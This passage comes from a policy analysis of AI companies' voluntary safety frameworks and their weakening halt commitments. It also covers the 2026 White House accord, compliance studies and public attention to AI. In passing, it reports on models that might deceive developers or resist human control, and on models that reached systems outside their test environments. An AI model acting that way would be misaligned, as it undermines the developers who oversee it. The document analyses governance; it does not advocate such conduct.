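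In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the framework and reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It could do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had changed, publicly announced the adjustment, judged that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI had made the announcement, but the company would decide for itself whether it had met the other conditions.

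Google DeepMind took a similar position in its Frontier Safety Framework. The first version, from May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In February 2025 Google added recommended security levels and a process for handling models that might deceive their developers. But it also said that some safeguards do little for society unless every company with similar models adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

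Google has a point about some safeguards. If five companies have equally dangerous models and one guards its weights poorly, a thief will target that one, and the security of the other four protects nobody from the stolen model. The argument is weaker for containing models that might hack other systems during testing, because each company that contains its own model prevents some accidents whatever the others do.

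These clauses can weaken one another. Suppose three companies protect their models at levels 8, 7 and 6 out of 10, and a newcomer releases a comparable model protected at level 3. If each of the three promises only to stay somewhat safer than the least careful rival, all of them could drop to 4 without breaking their promises. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it depends on OpenAI's own judgement when the company would be losing customers.

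Conditional promises could also help the companies stop together. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that offers to stop if everyone else stops risks much less than one that stops alone. Such an offer would work only if each company could confirm that the others had stopped. Nuclear utilities check on one another through INPO's inspectors, but AI companies have no equivalent.

### The late and thin frameworks

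Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, close to the deadline the companies had accepted in Seoul. Meta promised to stop developing any model whose risk was critical and not to release one whose risk was high. But these thresholds depended partly on whether the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival released a model that could cause the same harm, Meta's model could fall below the threshold, because it would no longer be the only way to cause that harm.

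xAI released only an eight-page draft that month. The draft applied to unspecified future models that were not yet in development, and xAI promised to finish it within three months. It missed that deadline and published a working version in August 2025. This one had the advantage of numbers, though one of them was surprisingly lenient: on a test of whether models lie under pressure, xAI aimed for a model to be dishonest less than half the time.

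Being late had few visible consequences for either company. xAI kept releasing models in the meantime, and both companies joined the White House's new accord in 2026.

### Which promises became weaker

The main revisions do not all go in one direction.

| Date | Clause changed | Stronger or weaker | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months between routine tests instead of three | Weaker | To avoid rushed, lower-quality testing |
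| February 2025 | Google adds security levels and a process for deceptive models | Stronger | Better understanding of the risks |
| February 2025 | Google makes adoption of safeguards depend partly on other companies | Weaker | Some safeguards work only if the whole field adopts them |
| April 2025 | OpenAI may relax requirements after a rival's unsafe release | Weaker, with conditions | The risks may have changed |
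| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Weaker | Other company policies can cover it |
| April 2025 | OpenAI introduces reports on whether safeguards are sufficient | Stronger | Clearer decisions about release |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its third security level | Weaker | A matter of the standard's scope |
| August 2025 | xAI replaces its draft with a policy for current models | Stronger | Completion of the draft |
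| September 2025 | Google adds harmful manipulation and expands its treatment of models that resist human control | Stronger | New research on these risks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its unilateral stop with roadmaps, reports and commitments tied to rivals | Weaker on stopping, stronger on reporting | Pausing alone could leave the least careful companies in front |

The content of the rows is a better guide to the trend than their number, because they are not equally important and a different observer might divide them differently. Most of the stronger clauses cover additional dangers or require additional documents, while most of the weaker ones change what a company must do when safeguards are expensive, such as stopping, testing again soon or protecting a model better than a rival does.

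OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of severe risks in April 2025, and five months later Google added nearly the same risk, harmful manipulation, to its own. Competition alone does not easily explain these opposite changes. The companies' researchers seem to disagree about which risks are serious, and their frameworks partly reflect that disagreement.

### What the compliance scores measure

The most direct study of the 2023 White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues. They turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen signatories on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

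A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, and it may have sensible reasons not to describe its security to potential thieves. This promise was therefore the hardest to verify from outside, though an auditor could check it fairly easily. The commitments would have been easier to assess if the companies had let an auditor in from the start.

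The scores are also likely to favour large companies with staff who write reports. A small developer that carefully protected its only model but published nothing about it would still score badly. The averages are therefore best read as a measure of how much companies disclose. By that measure, most companies did not act as if they had to account publicly for their promise to the president.

METR's list of missing frameworks shows only which companies published nothing under the Seoul commitments. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the quality of published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing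 practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so the companies could have improved considerably by borrowing from one another. Nearly all of them failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

These low marks are for the frameworks' wording, and a company could faithfully follow a badly written framework. Companies might also reasonably object to the standard. An airliner maker can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of flights, but nobody has comparable data on how often a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The lack of pause thresholds is harder to excuse, because setting them was part of the Seoul commitments.

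Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent about testing. Google said it was honouring its commitments. Both sides could defend their positions because the signatories had promised to assess models before release but had not agreed on a deadline for publishing the results.

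The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on their broader safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. A year earlier, OpenAI had received a D+ and Meta an F. Both companies' grades improved, but the institute changed its indicators between editions, and companies can gain marks by answering its questionnaire. The institute worries most about systems more capable than people, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control them.

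These studies measure different things, so together they don't show that companies do about half of what they promise. Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, SaferAI measured the quality of written policies, and the Future of Life Institute graded a mix of documents, conduct and plans.

### What the public cannot see

The companies have publicly kept some of their if-then promises. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same two months later when it decided to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology. Both companies applied their frameworks before release and at some expense. In each case the company added safeguards and then went ahead, which is the less demanding half of the promise. These cases provide no evidence about whether a company would stop if it found its safeguards inadequate.

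A company that never halts a model might have had adequate safeguards every time, or it might have set its thresholds too high, run tests that were too weak or persuaded itself to accept the remaining risk. Outsiders could not tell these cases apart. Even a halt could be hard to recognise, because companies also cancel and delay models for commercial reasons and seldom explain why.

The public also sees little of how companies use models internally before release, although a model can steal data or evade its restrictions inside a company as well as outside. And the public cannot know what a company would have done without any commitment. A developer might protect its weights mainly to keep them from competitors, so even a perfect score for security would not prove that its promise made a difference.

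State law now requires some frontier developers to publish their frameworks, which should make the frameworks harder to abandon altogether. Publication does not show outsiders whether the tests behind the frameworks were any good.

### Early access for the government

In 2026 the companies and the federal government added several new voluntary commitments. In the first, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would assess the models' capabilities and security before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

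President Trump extended the idea on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that he had shelved an earlier version less than two weeks before. Senior aides then persuaded him the administration could not put off a framework for the technology indefinitely. The earlier version would have required companies to provide access 90 days before public release. The signed order cut this to 30 days and changed little else of substance.

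The order left companies free to refuse. Venable's *New EO on AI, Innovation, and Security* (2026) quotes its statement that it creates no mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing models. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the window slightly differently from WIRED, as up to 30 days before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners. The difference could matter if a company shares a model with selected customers two months before the public launch, because officials whose window is counted back from the launch would see the model after those customers did.

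National security officials had until 1 August to design the scheme. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) says a group led by the National Security Agency was responsible for it, and calls the result secretive. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) describes a classified process for deciding which models the scheme covers. It says the government missed its deadline, because the date passed with no publicly confirmed framework. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the framework was late or secret. The scheme is difficult to use as evidence of compliance because the public does not know which models qualify or which companies have taken part.

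Venable nevertheless expects most frontier developers to participate. Once agencies establish tests and procedures, customers may expect developers to have gone through them, and a company that refuses could look careless. Customers would then put pressure on developers to participate, as distributors once pressured comics publishers to follow the Comics Code. That pressure would be weaker if the list of participants were secret, because customers couldn't favor companies for participating without knowing which ones had.

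Anthropic made a separate set of promises under much more pressure. In June, Commerce Department export controls had led the company to take two models offline. According to Spencer Fane, the department withdrew the controls almost three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to give the government early access to frontier models, share information about ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing power for joint research. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises.

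These promises are only loosely voluntary, because an official can punish Anthropic for breaking them. Evidence from nuclear power suggests that this threat should make the company more likely to comply. But the Commerce Department gave no criteria for restoring the controls and made no similar agreement with the rest of the industry. A nuclear operator can look up the safety rules the Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces, whereas Anthropic has to guess what would displease the department. The company may therefore learn to keep officials happy, which could improve safety or just its relations with Washington.

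### The accord of 29 September

The September accord came after several AI companies disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. But in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Stan (2026) relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. People familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

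A company leader therefore wrote much of the policy under which the government would leave safety to companies. This is close to what punctuated-equilibrium theory predicts inside a policy subsystem. It also shows that the companies were worried enough about outside pressure to want commitments to sign.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch, but according to Stan neither company was among the six that signed the new accord. Both were among the seven original signatories in 2023, only four of which joined the new accord. The list is shorter partly because the accord is aimed at companies that train the most capable models, but that does not explain why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, since both had published safety frameworks.

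Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks:

1. Each company has internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems without permission.
2. An internal team confirms that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
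3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company corrects the problems they find.

Several of these layers go further than the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised testing by outside experts but did not mention a standing auditor or a responsible board committee. As Mascellino describes them, none of the layers requires a company to halt a model that it cannot make safe. A company that discovers a serious problem must fix it, but the accord does not specify whether the company may keep training or selling the model in the meantime.

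The signatories face no penalty and no new regulatory requirement. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law, and committed to them whether or not that happens. This wording is vaguer than the 2023 text, in which the companies expected their promises to last until regulation replaced them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the line about legislation as keeping a tougher federal regime possible. It could equally help to postpone one, since legislators who oppose a bill can now point to measures that companies have already accepted.

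People who signed or promoted the accord disagreed about what it was for. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the moment when companies accepted responsibility for safety. Duball quotes Trump telling reporters that it would be hard for an outsider to get inside such complex models. That would be a problem for the accord, which depends on outsiders being able to assess them.

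### Auditors before standards

The accord set no dates. Trump soon created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the treasury secretary among the task force's members. A meeting between the task force and the companies produced the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December.

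Stan lists safety teams and outside auditors as due by 31 December 2026, and says each company must also announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by that date. The minimum standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

Companies have four weeks to hire auditors, who will start work before the minimum standards exist. An auditor could use the first month to learn how a company operates, but could not yet judge whether it meets the standards.

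Still, the deadlines have one advantage over the 2023 commitments, which is that they set a date for checking whether companies have complied. On 1 January 2027, a reporter can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. The 2023 commitment to prioritize research on societal risks gave no point at which anyone could say a company had failed to keep it.

### Whether self-checking can work

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, that the accord leaves AI companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. His objection applies to all four layers, because the later ones depend on the first. If a company's controls do not cover some danger, its internal team will still confirm that the existing controls work, and the auditor may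 too. The board will then receive two reassuring reports that do not cover the danger.

If four layers each independently caught half of all problems, together they would catch about 94 per cent (1 − 0.5⁴). But if 30 per cent of problems lay outside the scope the company chose, which no layer covers, the four layers would catch only 94 per cent of the other 70 per cent, or about 66 per cent of the total. Adding a fifth layer with the same scope would raise this only to about 68 per cent, while widening the scope could raise it much more.

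Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, goes further than Wheeler. In comments to NPR that Duball quotes, he calls for legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies, which imposes costs on the public. An auditor can tell a company that a model is unsafe, but the company still has to weigh the cost of waiting against the cost of releasing it. Liability would make releasing an unsafe model more expensive because the company would have to pay for more of the harm.

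Supporters see the accord, also called the Joint Commitment, as a sensible way to develop standards for a technology that changes quickly. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. He calls it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

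Wildeford had argued more fully for starting with voluntary measures, which let lawmakers see whether a practice works before they require it. Airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations long before regulators required many of them. According to Duball, Johnson gave a related reason for caution after the signing, saying that technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. If Congress had written that report into law, companies might now be following outdated rules.

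This argument is persuasive about detailed technical requirements, which could easily be wrong within a year. It is much less persuasive as a reason to have no penalties, because Congress could require each company to hire an independent auditor and act on its findings without telling the auditor which tests to use. Wildeford also worries that AI may move too quickly for the slow route aviation took, and that some failures could be too serious to learn from.

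Both sides could learn from the first audits. If an auditor reports a problem outside the company's chosen scope and the company fixes it at real expense, Wheeler's criticism will look too pessimistic. If every auditor examines only what the company selected and publishes nothing, supporters will have little to show legislators who want evidence that the approach works.

### Principles without signatures

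The most recent renewal is the least demanding. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions between leaders, published ten voluntary principles for AI. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), King Charles III had gathered people from the industry at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and confidential discussions followed. The aim was a "human-centred" approach in which AI supports human dignity and benefits society.

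News outlets described the companies' role differently. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, Faisal (2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories or means of enforcement. According to Faisal, people from Amazon and Microsoft also agreed to them, although neither company had signed the White House accord.

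If no company has formally signed, a future study like that of Wang and colleagues would have no signatories to score. The principles might still influence companies by giving employees and investors something to quote, and a royal reception attracts more attention than most policy documents. But counting every new document as growth in self-governance would give these principles the same weight as the accord, even though the accord assigns each company specific tasks with deadlines.

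### Erosion in one place and growth in another

The promise to stop has weakened. Anthropic removed its unilateral version in 2026, OpenAI and Google made their safeguards depend on what rivals do in 2025, and the new accord has no condition for halting. Three companies making similar changes over about a year is more than routine revision. Because they gave similar reasons, the shift also fits Wildeford's prisoner's dilemma better than the idea that each company simply learned more about the risks.

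Other parts of the commitments have grown. More companies publish frameworks than in 2023, those frameworks cover more dangers, and six companies have accepted auditors and board committees that none of them had promised at first. This is what Mahoney and Thelen call layering, in which new rules are added alongside old ones. The older commitments can weaken even as the total number rises.

For that reason, the arrangement as a whole does not meet the opening section's definition of erosion, which requires few steps toward stronger commitments. Halting conditions alone come close to meeting it. Federal policy has persisted. The government has gained early access to some models and a task force that sets dates, but it still relies mainly on companies to decide whether their models are safe enough.

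The new layers could make up for some of what was lost with the old promise. A good auditor might find a danger that a company would have missed on its own, and a board might delay a release even though no framework required it to. But somebody still has to act on what the reports and audits find. In 2023 Anthropic said in advance that it would stop, whereas the accord's signatories have promised that the right people will hear about the problem. Those people will have to decide what to do while their competitors keep going.

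## How public attention to AI and its image have changed

A company's board is more likely to delay a risky model if people outside the company are watching and believe the risk is real. Attention and policy image are therefore separate conditions. Early nuclear power received plenty of attention, but most of it was favorable. So more attention to AI threatens self-governance only if enough of it is critical.

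### Attention since 2022

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, counts the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* and *2025 State of State AI Policy* count state bills and laws. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, compares the state laws passed by 1 July with those passed by the same date a year earlier. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments, including the American one, for words connected with AI and automation.

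| What the count covers | Counted by | Earlier figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional AI hearings | Stanford HAI | 18 in 2022 | 131 in 2023, 102 in 2025 |
| AI bills introduced in the states | MultiState | Under 200 in 2023 | 634 in 2024, 1,208 in 2025 |
| AI laws enacted in the states | MultiState | 99 in 2024 | 144 in 2025 |
| AI laws enacted in the states by 1 July | Brennen | 121 in 2025 | 109 in 2026 |
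| Share of speeches on AI in 33 parliaments | Chueri and Törnberg | 1.06% in 2023 | 1.70% in January–April 2026 |

Congress's attention to AI jumped in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, and was still high two years later. The number of state AI bills seems to have climbed steeply rather than jumped. The parliamentary figures also climb, but they start in 2023, so they would not show any jump that ChatGPT caused.

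Witness numbers are a rough measure, because one hearing with eight witnesses counts as much as four hearings with two each. Congress's interest in AI was also growing before ChatGPT, though from a low base. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found 173 pieces of legislation in the 2019–2020 Congress that dealt with or mentioned AI. Mentions of AI in bills and congressional reports had more than tripled since the previous Congress.

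The number of AI bills in the states has grown much faster than the number of laws. About one AI bill in six became law in 2024 and about one in eight in 2025. By July 2026 the number of laws was slightly behind the previous year's, and only 29 states had passed one, compared with 39 a year earlier. Brennen thinks federal efforts to override state laws may have discouraged some legislatures.

News coverage is harder to trace. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 48,201 articles that mentioned AI in twelve English-language news outlets between January 2022 and September 2024. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. These are different collections, so they can't be combined into one series. They show that journalists wrote a great deal about AI, but not whether coverage grew suddenly or gradually.

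Companies have also been paying attention. *Generative Influence*, by Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of corporate lobbying, counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025. They made up a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and their number had grown by nearly 170 per cent in three years.

More hearings have also given companies more chances to speak. Industry supplied 13 per cent of the witnesses in the Congress that began in 2017 and 37 per cent in the current one. A mixed group that includes non-profits grew from 26 to 38 per cent, while the shares of government officials and academics fell. More hearings brought in more critics in the nuclear case, but in AI they seem to have brought in both critics and companies.

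Attention does not lead directly to law. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, describe research by Wolfe which found that news coverage affected how quickly American bills moved but had no direct effect on whether they passed. They see the press mainly as an amplifier. It helps politicians decide which of many signals to take seriously, and it can keep a feedback loop going after the original problem has stopped growing. In the mid-1980s, for example, crime coverage and new crime policies continued to reinforce each other after the crime rate had levelled off.

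### How journalists and politicians describe AI

AI had a critical image before ChatGPT. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, searched 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019 for words linked to innovation, ethics or competition with other countries. A tweet could count under more than one theme. Members hardly mentioned ethics or competition at the start, but by the end about half of their AI tweets touched on ethical and social problems and about a quarter on competition.

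Schiff also tested whether Congress follows the public, using 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI. In weeks when the public tweeted unusually often about AI, members of Congress also tweeted about it more, by about 22 per cent. The link was clear for innovation, uncertain for ethics and almost absent for competition. The effect is small, one or two extra tweets a week, and people who use the hashtag are hardly typical voters. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that public worry about AI turns into congressional worry.

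Piper and Pearman used two language models to identify the moral of each of 8,924 news articles, after filtering out those that weren't really about AI. Stories from North America emphasized risk, scepticism, greed and bias more than stories from China, India and the Middle East, and progress and cooperation less.

Most of the difference comes from the negative tone of North American journalism in general, rather than from a worsening image of the AI industry. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33 per cent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41 per cent of a sample of the region's articles on other subjects. When they adjusted for this general negativity, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5.

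North American stories that connected AI with health care, computer chips or finance were mostly positive, while the most negative stories were about politics. The study compares regions rather than years, and it ends in September 2024, so it cannot show whether coverage later became more negative.

Legislators have been more positive about AI than journalists, at least about jobs. Chueri and Törnberg used a language model to classify 5,317 speeches on AI and work from 33 parliaments, and checked its labels against 728 speeches that people had coded. The model labelled whether each speech presented AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and any responses it proposed. Of these responses, 55 per cent were ways to promote AI, such as investment and help for firms that adopt it, and 22 per cent were regulation or restriction.

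The United States was among the countries most inclined to see AI as an opportunity. Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties everywhere mostly took that view, while about nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis described AI as a threat. Governing parties were more positive than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg allowed for ideology. A change of government could therefore change the official image of AI even if nobody had learned anything new about the technology.

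The share of AI speeches that dealt with work also rose, from 18 per cent in 2023 to 34 per cent in early 2026. Because AI speeches also became more common overall, speeches on AI and work roughly tripled, from about 0.2 to about 0.6 per cent of everything members said, while other speeches on AI grew by about 30 per cent. The rise in speeches about work is weak evidence of how much legislators support frontier safety measures, because a legislator can believe that AI will create good jobs and still fear that it will help someone make a biological weapon.

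### What worries voters

American voters are uneasy about AI, according to several polls collected in Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). In March 2026, 80 per cent of respondents told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about AI. Seventy per cent thought it would probably reduce the number of jobs, up 14 points in a year.

The jobs question is the most useful of these because Quinnipiac asked it twice, and a rise of 14 points in a year is large. But it is only about employment, and the word "concerned" could cover anything from fraud to extinction. Neither question is about whether companies should keep deciding for themselves if their models are safe, and someone could answer yes to both without having an opinion on that.

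Neither party has won voters' trust on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March, 33 per cent said that neither party would handle AI well, 20 per cent preferred the Republicans and 19 per cent the Democrats. Either party could benefit from taking up the issue, but Chueri and Törnberg cite research which found that parties often avoid technological issues when it is unclear which party owns them. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call in April that he had not seen candidates "running hard" on AI safety. By September, Representative Bill Foster said that voters in his district often named AI as their top issue, though he had a reason to emphasise their interest because he was campaigning for a new House committee on AI.

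Members of Congress have shown some of the same diffuse unease, and they can all be alarmed about AI without agreeing on anything a law should do. Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April House roundtable where members of both parties voiced their fears. One Democrat worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, and one Republican asked about fake pornography. Another Republican feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force, which is nearly the opposite of what most safety researchers fear.

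### Insiders who ask for rules

Employees of AI companies made the sharpest challenge to the supportive image of AI in 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

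In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relays a report that his resignation was the main reason three senators from both parties began work on a safety bill.

On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. He also favoured global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". The same day, OpenAI emailed congressional offices to urge them to act.

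Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for a slowdown that month, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios. In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

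These calls matter in punctuated-equilibrium theory because they make public disagreements that insiders usually keep private. When the people who build the models say the technology is not under control, a senator with no technical training can quote a credible source, and officials find it much harder to dismiss critics as ignorant.

The order of events also resembles the early stages of the nuclear case, where scientists raised doubts first and hostile committees and courts came later. But the AI dissenters are more senior. The heads of several leading AI companies have publicly asked for limits on their own work, whereas utilities had strong reasons to defend the arrangement that paid for their reactors.

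Their requests do not necessarily mean that the subsystem is breaking up, because companies that call for a law usually hope to help write it. If OpenAI and Anthropic drafted a bill with friendly senators, it could end self-governance but still exclude the industry's critics and leave much the same people in charge of the details.

A company also risks little by asking for a law while Congress is at an impasse. Twenty days after OpenAI announced its campaign for mandatory requirements, it signed the White House accord, which has no penalties. A company can consistently want a law and accept a voluntary accord in the meantime, but it reveals more about what it wants when it supports a particular bill that includes fines and keeps supporting it after the details become expensive.

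### The race with China and the charge of capture

Supporters of self-governance have their own image of AI, as a contest that America must win. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), by an analyst who had testified at three hearings on AI, describes the race with China as the dominant concern in Congress. Senator Ted Cruz was already warning about China's progress in AI at a hearing in 2016.

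The Trump administration uses the AI race with China to argue against regulation. Its 2025 AI Action Plan argued that to keep America's lead, companies "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". If a safety rule delays an American model by three months and Chinese developers face no such delay, America loses three months of its lead. The quoted statement doesn't address how much that loss matters, which depends on the size of the lead and on whether the rule prevents an accident that would have caused a longer delay.

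Both parties talk about the race but draw different conclusions from it. Roll Call found Republicans using it to argue for coal power, faster permits and looser environmental rules. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used it to demand tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. One Republican, Blake Moore, worried that members repeated the phrase so often that it was replacing actual strategy. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepts that the competition is real but thinks politicians use it to "unlock" policies, including federal override of state laws, that should be justified on their own merits.

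The public is less committed to the AI race than Congress is. In a RAND survey from spring 2025, 37 per cent of respondents rated American leadership in AI as "critical", though others could have thought it important without choosing the strongest rating.

The second reply to the industry's calls is about motive. Axios reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, described Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often so that established companies can keep out new ones.

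This description fits some parts of the plan better than others. A company with billions in revenue can afford mandatory assessments and outside tests more easily than a start-up can, though exempting smaller companies would answer much of that objection. The proposed wait between models is an odd way to hold back rivals, because it would mainly restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic. Amodei may be sincerely afraid, and his plan may also help Anthropic. Congress could settle the practical question by looking at whom each clause binds, whatever his reasons.

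Critics could make a similar charge against the voluntary accord that Sacks welcomed, given Mark Zuckerberg's part in drafting it.

Trump has tried to change the image of AI more directly. On 29 September, the day of the accord, he signed an executive order to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official federal usage. Basu reports that Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law and promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

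Under the order, an ordinary chatbot bought by a federal agency is officially called Super Intelligence. It is too early to know whether the new name will make people feel better about the technology. It might make them feel worse, since critics already use "superintelligence" for the kind of AI they fear most. Senator Bernie Sanders had been preparing a bill to ban companies from developing superintelligence.

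The order could also distort future measurements of attention. Stanford HAI's count of state laws includes only those whose text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". A similar count of federal documents would fall as agencies adopted the new term, even if officials discussed the technology as much as before.

### Two images at once

Friendly and hostile images of AI now compete, but the published measurements do not show the hostile one displacing the friendly one, the way it did with nuclear power. As of early 2026, American legislators still talked about AI and work mainly as an opportunity, and as of 2024, North American journalists covered AI more favorably than most other subjects. Voters have grown more concerned, and part of the industry has publicly disagreed with the rest, but the image of AI as a race that America must win remains strong.

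Those measurements end before the letter, the resignation and Amodei's proposals, so they could have missed a recent shift. Classifying congressional speeches from the second half of 2026 in the same way would provide good evidence of a shift if threats had overtaken opportunities. The count would have to include speeches about danger in general, since the existing study covers only work.

Sometimes a single document contains both images. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to disclose risks to investors, so some of that wording may come from lawyers. But the two claims are also compatible, because both depend on the assumption that AI will be enormously powerful.

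For the same reason, the race with China may protect self-governance less than it appears to. If frontier models matter as much to national security as the administration believes, the government has a motive to control them. Brennen notes that the administration has opposed state rules for frontier models but has itself restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on security grounds. A serious incident might therefore persuade people who talk about the race to support binding controls, even if they never adopt the safety campaigners' image of AI. The controls would probably look more like export restrictions than like the safety frameworks.

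### Whether anger about data centres carries over

Americans have expressed their opposition to AI most clearly by voting against data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota.

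These results are striking, but a measure usually reaches the ballot where a project has already angered enough people to organise against it, so the votes don't measure what the average American thinks. Similar opposition has nevertheless appeared in state legislatures. For about fifteen years, state laws on data centres did little except give them tax breaks. In the first half of 2026, states passed 28 laws on data centres, many of which gave officials more control over their construction or operation. Republican states took part, with Alabama now reviewing large electricity contracts and Idaho limiting where data centres can buy water for cooling.

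Opponents of data centers complain mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, not about whether a model might escape its developers' control. A company could fully satisfy a town by lowering its bills or making the site quieter, without running any more safety tests. It could also build somewhere else.

State lawmaking follows the same pattern. By July 2026, states had passed the 28 laws on data centres and another 14 that year on companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner to the user. Only Illinois was about to enact a broad law on frontier models, and Connecticut had passed a single provision to protect whistleblowers. This suggests that anger at the AI industry does not spread easily from one subject to another, because frontier safety should otherwise have gained more from it.

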